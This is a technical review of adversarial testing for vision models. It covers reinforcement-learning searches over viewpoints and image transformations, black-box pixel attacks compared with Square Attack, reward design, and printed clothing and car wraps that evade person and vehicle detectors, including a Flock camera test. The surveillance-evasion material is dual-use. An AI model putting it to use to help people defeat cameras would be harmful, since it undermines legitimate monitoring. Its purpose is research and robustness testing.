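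That agent also did better than a simpler method, which repeatedly retrains the questioner on its own successful questions and reached 38.4%. Reinforcement learning may help more there because the space of possible questions is far larger and less regular than the space of possible values for six or nine numbers.

A tester can detect collapse by recording the number of distinct settings in each batch and the entropy of the policy's choice for each parameter. A choice among 100 equally likely values has an entropy of 6.6 bits, and a choice between two has 1 bit. If runs with different random seeds end at different failures, the classifier has many weaknesses and each run finds only one.

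One remedy is to run several agents and reward them for staying apart. *PoseExaminer* (Liu, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2023) used 320 agents to test programs that estimate a person's pose from a picture. On the most robust of four programs, 75.3% of the agents found a failure within 300 iterations. Each agent tested 50 pictures per iteration, so this stage could use up to 4.8 million pictures. Other remedies are to reward the policy for high entropy or to penalise settings that resemble failures already found. The remedy that takes the least extra computation is to save every failure from every batch, since the early batches are the most varied.

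### When every setting earns the same reward

If all the settings in a batch earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so the update is zero and the agent learns nothing. This happens when the classifier returns only labels and every label is correct, or when it is so confident that its outputs barely change between settings.

Basing the reward on the logarithm of the ratio between the right and wrong classes' confidences can solve the second problem. Suppose one setting leaves a two-class classifier 99.99% confident in the right answer and another leaves it 99.9% confident. The confidences differ by less than a thousandth, but the log ratios are 9.2 and 6.9, which differ enough for the agent to learn from. A tester with access to the classifier's raw scores can get the same number by subtracting the wrong class's score from the right class's.

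Sagar and colleagues' reward loses such a signal because it is −1 for every correct answer, so a setting that nearly fools the classifier earns no more than one that has no effect. For a wrong answer, the reward is a constant times roughly the logarithm of s / (1 − s), where s is the classifier's confidence in that answer. If the constant is 1 or more, a wrong answer with 20% confidence earns −1.4 or less, which is lower than the reward for a correct answer. The agent therefore learns to prefer confident errors and may avoid settings that cause low-confidence ones.

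Cross-entropy has a different drawback. It gives a reward of 4.6 when confidence in the true class is 1% and 9.2 when it is 0.01%, though both are clear errors. An agent that has already fooled the classifier can therefore keep pushing towards one extreme setting, which encourages collapse. A reward based on the drop in confidence is almost the same in both cases.

The same difficulty affects much larger models. Fragkiadaki, Chen and Liu (2026) trained vision-language models to find objects in cluttered pictures in *Learning to Persist in Visual Search*. Standard reinforcement learning stalled on hard pictures because the models gave up after failed attempts, which left nothing to learn from. Guiding the models to keep exploring after a failure raised accuracy on hard problems from 50% to 66%. These models search for objects rather than classifier errors, so the remedy may not carry over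 directly. For a transformation search, a simpler first step is to try a few hundred random settings and check that their rewards differ. If they don't, the tester should change the reward before training an agent.

### Searching for viewpoints

In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) applied a closely related search to real objects. They took 100 pictures of each object and used them to train a neural radiance field, a network that learns the colour and density at each point in space and can then draw the object from new angles. The search policy is a bell curve for each of six camera parameters (three angles and three shifts), and the search adjusts each curve's centre and width.

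The update multiplies the loss by the gradient of the log-probability, as policy gradient does, although Dong and colleagues took it from evolution strategies. Sampling avoids computing gradients through the rendering, which would have needed more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory for a single picture of 400 by 400 pixels. Each search used 50 viewpoints per step for 100 steps, or 5,000 pictures per object.

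To prevent collapse, they added a reward for entropy with an adjustable weight. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on 100 synthetic objects, where spread is the standard deviation of the camera's horizontal angle.

| Weight on entropy | Errors across the learned viewpoints | Errors at the central viewpoint | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 96% | 4.6° |
| 0.001 | 90.6% | 98% | 15.7° |
| 0.01 | 88.8% | 98% | 21.6° |
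| 1 | 77.0% | 92% | 23.9° |

A weight of 0.01 made the range of harmful viewpoints almost five times as wide and reduced the error rate across them by only about three percentage points. A wide range is useful because nobody can place a camera at exactly the chosen angle. Dong and colleagues filmed eight real objects from near the viewpoints they had found. ResNet-50 misclassified at least 81% of the frames for seven objects and none for the eighth, an orange.

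Random viewpoints within the same limits fooled ResNet-50 54% of the time, so the search clearly found a region where the network fails more often than average. However, as with FLARE, the comparison doesn't include the worst viewpoint from as many random draws as the search used, which would probably also have fooled the network on nearly every object. The argument for learning is again that it finds a whole region of failures.

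The viewpoints also fooled other models. Dong and colleagues used viewpoints found by attacking ResNet-50 to build ImageNet-V, a test set of 10,000 pictures, and tested 40 classifiers on it. Most were 70% to 80% accurate on ordinary views of the same objects, but none exceeded 50% on ImageNet-V. Other testers can reuse a fixed set like this without repeating the search, though it will miss weaknesses that ResNet-50 does not share.

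*Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) criticizes ViewFool for using a single bell curve, which can cover only one cluster of viewpoints that fool the classifier, and for being too slow to use during training. It proposes GMVFool, which learns a mixture of several bell curves. In tests reported in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), a mixture of five found more varied viewpoints than ViewFool and took less time per object.

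In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) generate harmful 3D changes from a single photograph, instead of the hundred used in earlier work. They found that these changes mislead vision-language models, and they reproduced the changes with physical objects. According to *SPHINX* (2026), many recent methods for testing self-driving software train a generator to produce bad scenarios, sometimes adapted to a given context, instead of searching directly for each one.

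## Agents that edit an image step by step and learn across images

The adversarial examiner and ViewFool start a new search for each object, so nothing they learn about one object helps with the next. Another kind of agent edits an image one change at a time and reuses its policy across images. If a classifier tends to fail in similar ways on different images, an agent trained on thousands of photographs should need fewer queries to find an error on a new one.

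Suppose such an agent is testing the road-sign classifier. As in the bicycle example, the state is the current picture and the classifier's confidences, and the reward is the drop in confidence. If a slight blur lowers the confidence in the correct speed limit, the agent might dim the picture next. On a sign where blur had no effect, it might rotate the picture instead. The transition function determines the next state from the current state and the action.

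### Three systems and what they change

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues presented L2T in *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (CVPR 2024). L2T chooses image transformations, but uses them only to craft pixel-level changes that fool several models. Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues described RLAB, which adds noise, blur or other distortions to small patches of an image, in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025). In *Adversarial Agents* (2025), Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues trained an agent that changes a few pixel values at a time.

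| | L2T | RLAB | Domico and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The altered image and a probability for each operation | Patches ranked by sensitivity, class confidences and recent distortion | The current image, its true label and the classifier's output |
| Action | Draw pairs of image operations | Choose how many patches to distort and how many to restore | Change three pixel values slightly |
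| Transition | Shift every pixel along a gradient averaged over transformed copies | Make the changes and query the classifier | Query the classifier and keep the change only if it helps |
| Reward | Loss of a substitute model | Shift in confidence per unit of added distortion | Fall in the true class's lead, with or without a distortion penalty |
| Carried to the next image | Nothing | The policy | The policy |

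These agents' results are evidence about learning step by step and across images. They apply only indirectly to searching over transformation parameters, because none of the agents sets one rotation angle or blur strength for the whole image.

### L2T uses transformations to craft pixel changes

An attacker who cannot query the target model can craft an adversarial example on a surrogate model, whose gradients are available, and hope it also fools the target. An example crafted on only one version of an image often fits the surrogate too closely to fool the target. Attackers therefore compute the gradients on rotated, cropped or partly masked copies of the image, and L2T learns which of these transformations to use.

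In each of ten rounds, L2T draws ten pairs of operations from a pool of 100 (ten versions of each of ten types). It applies each pair to the current image, averages the resulting gradients and moves every pixel value by 1.6 (on a scale of 0 to 255) in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss, so no value moves by more than 16 in total. After each round, L2T also uses a form of policy gradient to make operations that produced a high loss more likely to be drawn.

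The attack makes small changes to the pixels but leaves the photograph in its original position, so a successful attack doesn't show whether the target tolerates rotation or cropping.

The order of operations can matter. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, each of three rounds applied one of five operations, giving 125 possible sequences. Shuffling parts of the image, rotating it, and then shuffling again produced an image that fooled all nine test models, while another sequence fooled only five. Ten rounds would give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences.

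With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, L2T's average attack success rate was 90.0%, compared with 52.4% for operations chosen at random. Across nine surrogates, the gap ranged from 31 to 39 percentage points. L2T also beat the strongest competing method by 8.7% on Google's image-recognition service and 12.6% on Microsoft's.

Learning probably doesn't explain the whole gap. L2T draws ten pairs of operations in each of ten rounds, so it tries each of the 100 operations only about twice per image. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues drew just one pair per round, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. The success rate was still 75.7%, well above the figure for random choice, so the random baseline probably differed in some other way too. L2T also resets its probabilities for each image, so its success is not evidence that a policy learned on one image helps with another.

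### Square Attack, a rival that needs no training

Learning agents are usually compared with Square Attack, a random search over pixel changes. At each step, the attack adds a square patch of changed pixels at a random position, queries the classifier, and keeps the patch if the loss rises (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, *Square Attack*, 2019). *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) explains that the squares shrink on a fixed schedule and that every step uses the whole distortion budget. The large early squares find a rough pattern, which the smaller ones then refine.

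On ImageNet, this method needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the previous best attack of its kind. It also beat some attacks that use the model's gradients. An agent that takes millions of queries to train therefore has to improve on a method that works from the first image.

### RLAB chooses how many patches to distort

RLAB divides a photograph into patches, which measure 2 by 2 pixels in the main tests. It applies a weak distortion to the patches to estimate how much distorting each one lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct class, and it makes a similar estimate for removing distortions it has already added. The agent receives the two resulting ranked lists, the class confidences and the amount of distortion over the last four steps, but not the picture.

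The agent then chooses how many patches to distort from the top of one list, up to eight, and a smaller number to restore from the top of the other. The user supplies the type of distortion, such as Gaussian noise, blur, a brightness change or dead pixels. If the user supplies several types, the agent starts each step by picking one. Restoring patches lets the agent undo a poor early choice without having to look many steps ahead.

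A dueling deep Q-network (DQN) makes the decision. It estimates the total future reward of each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. "Dueling" means that the network estimates the value of the current state separately from the advantage of each action in that state.

The reward is the change in a score called probability dilution, divided by the change in distortion. With p for the confidence in the true class and q for the confidence in its closest rival, the score is

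**PD = −1 / ln(1/p) + 1 / ln(1/q)**

with a further term for each extra rival. If p falls from 99% to 90% while q rises from 0.5% to 5%, PD rises by about 90. If p then falls to 60% and q rises to 35%, PD rises by only about 8. Like the log ratio described earlier, PD therefore gives a strong signal while the classifier is still almost certain.

Against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, RLAB with Gaussian noise needed 178 queries on average and succeeded on every image, while Square Attack needed 401 and succeeded on 99.8%. Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues tested an earlier version of RLAB on VGG-16 in their 2023 paper, *Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning*. It needed 98 queries, fewer than Square Attack's 142 but more than CG-Attack's 77.

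These counts may leave out most of the images that RLAB sends to the classifier, which would matter to anyone paying for each query. A 224-by-224-pixel image contains 12,544 patches of this size. If the sensitivity test sends one image per patch, 178 steps use about 2.2 million images, which would take 37 minutes per photograph at 1,000 images a second. Sarkar and colleagues describe the test as a single parallel operation that takes little time on a graphics card, and do not say how it counts towards the total. But they set both the maximum number of steps and the query budget at 3,500, which suggests that they count one query per step.

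Part of RLAB's efficiency may also come from the ranked lists, which determine where the distortion goes. The reported tests vary the patch size and distortion strength, but none replaces the agent with a fixed rule such as "distort the top four patches and restore the top three". That comparison would show how much the policy contributes.

RLAB succeeded on every image in every test in the next table, but the distortion varied widely. L2 distortion is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 150,528 colour values, each on a scale of 0 to 1. The last column converts it to a typical change per value.

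| Distortion and patch size | Average queries | Average L2 distortion | Typical change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 2 × 2 | 178 | 2.48 | 0.6% |
| Brightness, 2 × 2 | 266 | 3.93 | 1.0% |
| Gaussian blur, 2 × 2 | 201 | 5.33 | 1.4% |
| Dead pixels, 2 × 2 | 75 | 13.58 | 3.5% |
| Gaussian noise, 16 × 16 | 133 | 32.16 | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise, 32 × 32 | 114 | 63.45 | 16.4% |

The largest patches needed about a third fewer queries but produced 26 times as much distortion, so a low query count means little unless the distortion is also reported.

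Sarkar and colleagues present noise, blur and brightness changes as natural distortions, and testers may find this choice of filters useful. But RLAB adds noise to the patches where it does the most harm, rather than across the whole picture as a camera does. A classifier that fails under RLAB's noise may therefore still be reliable on noisy photos taken at night.

### An agent that changes three pixel values at a time

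Domico and colleagues' agent attacks classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs, each of which has 3,072 colour values. At each step, the agent picks three values and changes each by at most 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1. The program then queries the classifier once and computes the margin, which is the output for the true class minus the highest output for any other class. In the simpler of two versions, called RL Max Loss, the program keeps the change only if the margin falls. The reward is the fall in the margin. The episode ends when the classifier makes an error or the agent runs out of steps.

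They trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used form of policy gradient. Basic policy gradient uses each batch of trials for one update. PPO uses a batch several times, which saves queries, but has to stop the policy from drifting too far from the one that collected the data. For each action, let r be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Let A be its advantage, the amount by which the rewards that followed exceeded the prediction of a second network. With Domico and colleagues' initial settings, PPO maximises the average of

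**min(r × A, clip(r, 0.9, 1.1) × A)**

where clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it. If an action has an advantage of 1, raising r from 1 to 1.1 increases the expression from 1 to 1.1. Raising r further adds nothing, so the update stops favouring that action until the agent has collected new trials.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, used a ResNet-50 classifier that was 95.67% accurate on unaltered images. RL Max Loss fooled it on 59.1% of images before training and 75.0% after 5,000 training episodes. The second agent, RL Min Norm, which has a distortion penalty, improved from 60.7% to 86.6%. Training also cut the median number of queries in a successful attack from 1,001 to 554 for RL Max Loss and from 961 to 608 for RL Min Norm.

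The results before training are high largely because the transition's acceptance rule keeps only the changes that help. An untrained agent proposes changes at random, so the system is already a random search much like Square Attack. Training improves the proposals. Reports on such an agent should include the untrained agent's results, as Domico and colleagues did, because otherwise successes due to the acceptance rule look like learned ones.

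The policy worked about as well on photographs that the agent had not trained on. RL Max Loss succeeded on 75% of them, the same rate as on training photographs, and RL Min Norm succeeded on 85%, down from 87%. This is the clearest evidence from the three systems that an agent can learn something general about a classifier. Both sets of photographs came from CIFAR-10 and the classifier was the same, so the test doesn't show whether the policy would work on another camera's images or on a retrained model.

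### How much better than Square Attack

The first version of the paper also compared the agents with Square Attack over a stream of 5,000 images, averaging the agents' figures over RL Max Loss and RL Min Norm.

| Attack | Success rate | Median queries | Average L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 69.1% | 784 | 0.425 |
| Agents, first 100 episodes | 65.6% | 1,279 | 0.361 |
| Agents, last 100 episodes | 82.2% | 831 | 0.411 |

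By the end, the agents succeeded 13.1 percentage points more often, but they still used slightly more queries than Square Attack. The methods had different distortion limits, although their distortion figures look equal. Square Attack always distorts images up to its limit, which was 0.4 in one test and 0.45 in the other. RL Max Loss could go up to 0.5 and RL Min Norm had no fixed limit, so both could change easy images lightly and hard ones more. A Square Attack with a limit of 0.5 would have been a fairer comparison for RL Max Loss.

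A later version, for the 2026 CVPR Findings, reports as its main result 17% more success with 31% fewer queries. These figures match the test on VGG-16 with SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. In that test, the agent's average distortion was 0.42 and Square Attack's was 0.30. More distortion makes any attack more likely to succeed, as Domico and colleagues found when they varied the agent's distortion limit. At equal distortion, the agent succeeded 60% of the time and Square Attack 48%. The agent still had a clear advantage of 12 percentage points, but Square Attack did better on some other combinations of model and dataset.

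### When training pays for itself

Suppose training takes C queries, a search without training takes q₀ queries per image and the trained agent takes q₁. The agent has repaid its training after

**n = C / (q₀ − q₁)**

attacks. Against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, Square Attack took 350 queries and the agent 259, a saving of 91 per attack. The later experiments trained the policy for 1,200 updates. Their cost depends on how many queries the agent makes before each update, which Domico and colleagues do not state for those experiments.

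Stable-Baselines3, the library they used, defaults to 2,048 steps per update (*Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*). This applies to each environment, meaning each copy of the attack running in parallel, so 32 copies would make 32 times as many queries. The first version of the paper lists 4,096 steps and 32 environments but doesn't make clear whether the 4,096 is a total.

| Queries per update | Training queries | Attacks needed to break even |
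|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2.46 million | 27,000 |
| 4,096 | 4.92 million | 54,000 |
| 65,536 (2,048 in each of 32 environments) | 78.6 million | 864,000 |

The middle row may be the most accurate. In the first version, 5,000 episodes of roughly 1,000 queries each add up to about 5 million queries. But even 27,000 attacks would be nearly three passes over the CIFAR-10 test set. A tester with 1,000 road signs would need 27 rounds on an unchanged classifier to reach that number, and retraining the classifier on the errors from one round may make the policy out of date for the next.

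RLAB's training also takes many queries. Sarkar and colleagues trained it on 80% of the validation images, or 40,000 photographs for ImageNet. At 178 queries each, that is 7.1 million queries, and early episodes were probably longer. RLAB uses 223 fewer queries per image than Square Attack, so it would take about 32,000 attacks to make up for the training queries, if RLAB's queries are counted in the most favourable way.

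Domico and colleagues answer that an attacker reuses the policy in a sustained campaign against one model, such as a content filter, so each attack after training takes less effort. They add that an attacker could spread the training queries over a long period to avoid notice, or train on a surrogate and send the target none of them. The agent also produces adversarial examples while it trains, so the training queries are not all wasted. These arguments are good for someone who attacks the same model hundreds of thousands of times, but they are much weaker if the model's owner updates it every month.

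For a tester who owns the model, running time matters more than the number of queries. At 1,000 images a second, 2.46 million queries take only 41 minutes. On a commercial service, they would cost about $2,460 at $0.001 each, the price Pei and colleagues paid. Square Attack chooses its next square almost instantly, but the agent has to run its own network at every step. With 259 steps instead of 350, the agent saves time only if choosing an action takes less than about 35% as long as a query.

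*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) describes an agent that avoids the problem by attacking each image with no pretraining. Its policy is two lists of 3,072 numbers, and the network that predicts rewards has a single hidden layer of six units. The program updates both several times after each query to learn as much as possible from it. All training queries count towards the attack, so the query count can be compared directly with Square Attack's, but the agent does not learn from earlier images.

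### Rewards that lead to the wrong behaviour

An agent increases whatever its reward measures, even when its designer wanted something else. Huang, Zhou and colleagues encountered this problem in *Universal Distributional Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with DBAR, an attack that uses only the classifier's labels. DBAR samples one complete pattern of pixel changes per image. Its reward is 1 divided by the largest pixel change if the label flips, and the negative of that value if it does not.

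If the agent succeeds with probability p when making changes of size s, its average reward is (2p − 1) / s. With 90% success at a size of 0.04, that is 20. With 75% success at a size of 0.02, it is 25. The agent can therefore earn more reward by making smaller changes that fail more often. When they trained one policy for many CIFAR images, the reward did rise as the changes shrank, while the success rate slowly fell. They suggest giving successful attacks more weight in the reward. The trained policy still fooled the classifier on about 50% of CIFAR-10 images and 60% of CIFAR-100 images with no queries during the attack, an advantage few label-only attacks have.

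Dividing by distortion can also produce misleading rewards in RLAB. An action may lower the classifier's confidence and also reduce the total distortion by restoring heavily distorted patches. Both changes are desirable, but the change in PD is positive and the change in distortion is negative, so the formula gives a negative reward. If the distortion hardly changes, the division produces a huge reward for a trivial effect. RLAB always distorts more patches than it restores, which makes both cases less common. Subtracting a penalty for distortion avoids both problems.

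In RL Max Loss, the rewards over an episode add up to the margin at the start minus the margin at the end, so an agent can't collect extra reward by repeatedly lowering and restoring the classifier's confidence. Successful attacks on the same image earn about the same total however long they take, so the incentive to finish quickly comes from the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps later counts for 37% as much.

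The most damaging mistake is to use a reward that an agent can earn by ruining the image, such as by blackening it or blurring it to a uniform grey. L2T's updates have a related weakness, because an operation that hides the object raises the surrogate's loss without improving the pixel changes. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations of operations destroy information the attack needs. Requiring high confidence in a wrong class doesn't prevent the problem, because unrecognisable images can also produce it, and the search in *SPOOF* found such images with very little computation.

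Step-by-step agents can also ruin an image through changes that are each harmless, so limiting the size of each step isn't enough to prevent damage. Dimming a picture by a tenth is barely noticeable, but after 20 such steps the pixels have only 12% of their original brightness.

### A hard limit or a penalty

Domico and colleagues tested both ways of restraining an agent. RL Max Loss has a hard limit of 0.5 on L2 distortion. If a proposed change would take the image to a distance of 0.6, the program scales the whole alteration down by 0.5/0.6 before it queries the classifier. RL Min Norm has no such limit and instead subtracts a penalty for added distortion. Its reward is

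**c × (fall in the margin) − (rise in distortion)**

and the program keeps a change only if this number is positive. Suppose a change lowers the margin by 0.02 and adds 0.015 to the distortion. With c = 1 the result is 0.005, so the program keeps the change. With c = 0.5 it is −0.005, so the program discards it. At c = 0 the agent earns nothing for fooling the classifier, and at c = 100 distortion hardly matters.

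By the end of training, RL Min Norm succeeded 8.3% more often than RL Max Loss. Its average distortion was also higher (0.48 compared with 0.37), so part of its advantage came from changing the image more. It varied much more between runs, too.

The penalty also restrains the agent less as the distortion grows over an episode. Changing three values by 0.01 adds 0.017 to the L2 distortion if the picture is untouched, but only 0.0004 if the distortion is already 0.4 and those values have not been changed before. The same fall in the margin may therefore be too small to justify the first change but more than enough to justify a later one.

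A penalty suits an attacker who wants the smallest change that fools the classifier and can inspect the results. A tester who has already asked people which transformations preserve the label should use a hard limit, because a penalty lets the agent cross that limit whenever the reward is large enough. The tester can still add a small penalty inside the limit to find milder failures first.

### Adapting the design to transformation parameters

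For the road-sign classifier, the state could be the current picture, its six settings and the classifier's confidences. Each action would move one setting up or down by one step, such as one degree for rotation, giving 12 possible actions. The reward could be the fall in the log ratio of the classifier's confidence in the correct class to its confidence in the highest-scoring wrong class, and an episode could last 20 steps.

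The transition needs the most care. The program should store the total settings, keep each one within its range, and apply them all to the original picture at every step. Rotating the previous picture each time would blend neighbouring pixels 20 times, and a weakness to blur might then be mistaken for a weakness to rotation.

Domico and colleagues' rule of keeping only helpful changes would also be a poor choice here. In the earlier example, the loss for a photograph has a small peak at 6° and the classifier makes an error at 14°. Under the rule, an agent that turns the photograph one degree at a time would get stuck at 6°, where the gradient search stopped. Without the rule, the agent can learn to accept a temporarily lower loss to reach the error.

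The first baseline for this agent should be 20 random draws per sign, because they use the same number of queries. Each action moves only one setting by one step, so unless the steps are large, the agent cannot reach 10° of rotation, full blur and strong dimming together in 20 steps. A random draw can reach any combination in one query. The tester should train the policy on signs outside the test sample, then compare it with both the random draws and an untrained version of itself. If the trained policy beats both on new signs, the earlier formula gives the number of signs needed to offset its training.

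## From image files to printed patterns and real cameras

The searches described so far edit image files, so the program sets every transformation parameter. Someone who prints a pattern on a shirt or a car chooses only the pattern. The angle, distance, light and folds in the fabric vary with the camera's position, the weather and the wearer's movements. The printer and camera also alter the colours. A printed pattern therefore has to cause errors under nearly all the conditions that occur, while a tester editing image files only has to find one combination of parameters that causes an error.

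### Averaging over conditions nobody controls

The usual method, called expectation over transformation, judges a pattern by its average effect under many random conditions:

**minimise the average of C(t(p)) over random conditions t**

Here p is the pattern and t is one random combination of conditions, such as an angle, a distance and a brightness. t(p) is the picture a camera would record under those conditions, and C is the detector's confidence that the picture contains a person or car. The program draws a batch of these combinations, simulates a picture for each and averages the confidences. It then changes the pattern to lower the average and repeats with new conditions.

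Some invented figures show why this matters:

| Pattern | Confidence head-on | At 15° | At 30° | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 85% | 90% | 60% |
| B | 35% | 40% | 45% | 40% |

If the detector reports a person whenever its confidence is above 50%, pattern A works only from the front, while B works at all three angles. A search that used one photograph taken from the front would choose A.

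Averaging over random conditions multiplies the number of queries and makes scores uncertain. With 50 conditions per pattern, testing 10,000 patterns takes 500,000 queries. A pattern that works half the time would usually succeed in 18 to 32 of its 50 trials, so a search can easily prefer a lucky pattern to a better one. The winning pattern therefore needs a new test under conditions the search did not use.

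### What printed clothing has achieved

The simulation also has to include the conditions that matter. For *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) filmed people moving in T-shirts printed with a checkerboard and used the checkerboard's distortions to model how fabric folds. They compared a pattern designed using this model, one designed without it, and an earlier pattern designed for a piece of cardboard. The table shows the share of video frames in which each pattern fooled YOLOv2, an older object detector. A frame counted only if the detector missed the wearer but found another person in ordinary clothes.

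| Test | Designed with folds | Designed without folds | Earlier cardboard pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 74% | 48% | 24% |
| Real shirt, indoors | 64% | 39% | 19% |
| Real shirt, outdoors | 47% | 36% | 17% |
| Real shirt, new places and people | 59% | 34% | 17% |
| Real shirt, overall | 57% | 37% | 18% |

The best pattern worked well up to about 20° from head-on and 4 metres away. Its success rate dropped sharply at 30°, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not record the pattern clearly. When the wearer sat down, which hid part of the shirt, the pattern succeeded in only 32% of frames.

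The pattern's success also depended heavily on which detector it was designed for. In digital tests, patterns designed for either YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN fooled the other detector in only 10% to 13% of frames. A pattern designed for both succeeded in 53% of frames on YOLOv2 and 47% on Faster R-CNN, compared with 74% and 61% for patterns designed for each alone.

Success per frame overstates how well a person is hidden, because a camera records many frames. If frames were independent, a shirt that works in 57% of them would hide its wearer for ten frames in a row only 0.4% of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true figure is higher, but a system that needs to detect the person in only one frame would still have many chances. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, point out that patterns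 designed frame by frame quickly lose their effect as people move and the camera angle changes. They design theirs by averaging over whole simulated walks, and report that the printed clothes worked reliably indoors and outdoors.

Clothes that cover more of the body have achieved higher success rates. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a printed shirt and trousers on two people who turned in circles in front of a camera. The clothes succeeded in 96.06% of frames against Faster R-CNN and in more than 64.84% against each of nine defended versions. A related digital test suggests that the design matters as well as the coverage. The undefended detector's average precision, a score that falls with missed people and false alarms, was 88.5% with a random texture and 0.03% with an adversarial one. The researchers used the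 defended models when they designed the clothes, so the result is stronger evidence that those defences can be beaten than that the clothes would work against an unknown camera.

Other recent tests also report high success. In *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a black T-shirt whose pattern appears when heated, and report success above 80% in varied real settings. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports success above 90% at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) used a larger test than many, with five volunteers, 116 videos and 5,220 pairs of visible and thermal images, and included ordinary clothes and random patterns for comparison.

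These percentages are hard to compare because the researchers defined success differently. Xu and colleagues counted a detection only at 70% confidence or more, while Zhang and colleagues used 50%. A person detected with 60% confidence would count as hidden in the first study and visible in the second.

The small number of wearers is another weakness. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) reviewed physical tests of hats, clothing and glasses designed to evade cameras. According to VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020), the reviewers found that clothing tests rarely varied the wearer's height or weight, or how the clothes were worn. The problem persists in Zhang and colleagues' work, which used two wearers, both between 178 and 188 cm tall.

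### How much a pattern loses on a real car

In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a Peugeot 307 in a pattern that had worked in simulation. They collected 394 daytime pictures of the car with and without the wrap. The table shows how often three detectors missed the car.

| Detector | Simulation, no pattern | Simulation, pattern | Real car, no pattern | Real car, pattern |
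|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% | 59.5% | 3.9% | 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% | 63.2% | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% | 63.3% | 0% | 2.5% |

For YOLOv5, the pattern added 31 percentage points to the miss rate in simulation but only 13 on the real car. The simulated cars were harder to detect even without a pattern, so the simulation probably made the detectors look weaker than they are. The newer YOLO11 missed 7.4% of the pictures of the wrapped car. Two older detectors missed slightly fewer pictures of the wrapped car than of the bare one, perhaps because the researchers took the two sets of pictures a week apart.

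Part of the loss comes from this particular wrap. Di and colleagues had designed the pattern for a different car and for YOLOv3, then stretched, cropped and enlarged it to fit the Peugeot. A wrap designed for the Peugeot and the detector being tested would probably lose less.

Other losses are harder to avoid. At dusk, YOLOv5's miss rate on the wrapped car was only 7.6%, because the camera recorded less of the pattern's fine detail. The uncovered windows, wheels and headlights also helped the detectors recognise the car. From a drone, which photographed mostly the fully covered roof, detectors labelled the car a snowboard, a bottle or a mobile phone.

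### The noRecognition project

The best-known current attempt is noRecognition, the project behind the patterned Toyota mentioned earlier. Its founder, Bill Swearingen, presented it at the Black Hat and Def Con security conferences in August 2026. Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports that he ran 31.7 million digital tests. He spent a year on the project, so he averaged about one test per second. According to TechSpot, the work began with attacks on individual open-source detectors and grew into a reinforcement-learning model that generates patterns and improves them after each failure.

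Accounts of the method differ. Shostack (2026), in *The Sessions I'm Genuinely Excited About at Black Hat 2026 (Adam's version)*, mentions 61 attack techniques. Price, in *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year (Kymberlee's version)*, describes a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search. The blog post *DarkCogswell* (hamradio.my, 2026), which summarises the project's research, describes one group of computers that follows gradients and another that combines evolutionary search with reinforcement learning.

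These descriptions may all be accurate, but none compares the methods at the same number of tests, so the project isn't evidence that reinforcement learning was necessary. Xu, Zhang, Zhou and their colleagues all used gradients, which suit patterns with many adjustable colours.

Swearingen also says his patterns have beaten all 11 open-source models he tried. According to the blog post, these are five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition networks, so the claim covers three different tasks. His goal is still a single pattern that beats them all. Price says the models have the same architectures as those in commercial systems, but the weights may differ, so the commercial models may not have the same weaknesses.

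The blog post reports that, in simulation, patterns covering a whole garment prevented detection in 148 of 240 tests (61.7%) on a person detector extracted from a commercial camera, and in 90% of tests on YOLOv5. The people in the tests were not in the images used to design the patterns, which guards against lucky results. The project compares each pattern with a plain black garment of the same size, to separate the pattern's effect from that of covering the body. The post doesn't give the black garment's score for these tests, so it is unclear how much of the 61.7% is due to the pattern.

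The main physical evidence is a test with Donut Media, a car channel, which wrapped the Toyota, a 2009 Yaris, and drove it past a Flock camera. Swearingen told the news site TechCrunch in August that the test had proved the pattern effective. The video, released later, showed more limited success. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera was over 90% confident that the bare car was a vehicle. Swearingen says the camera saves a picture only when its confidence is at least 75%. The camera still detected the car when its body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows too, which blocked the driver's view.

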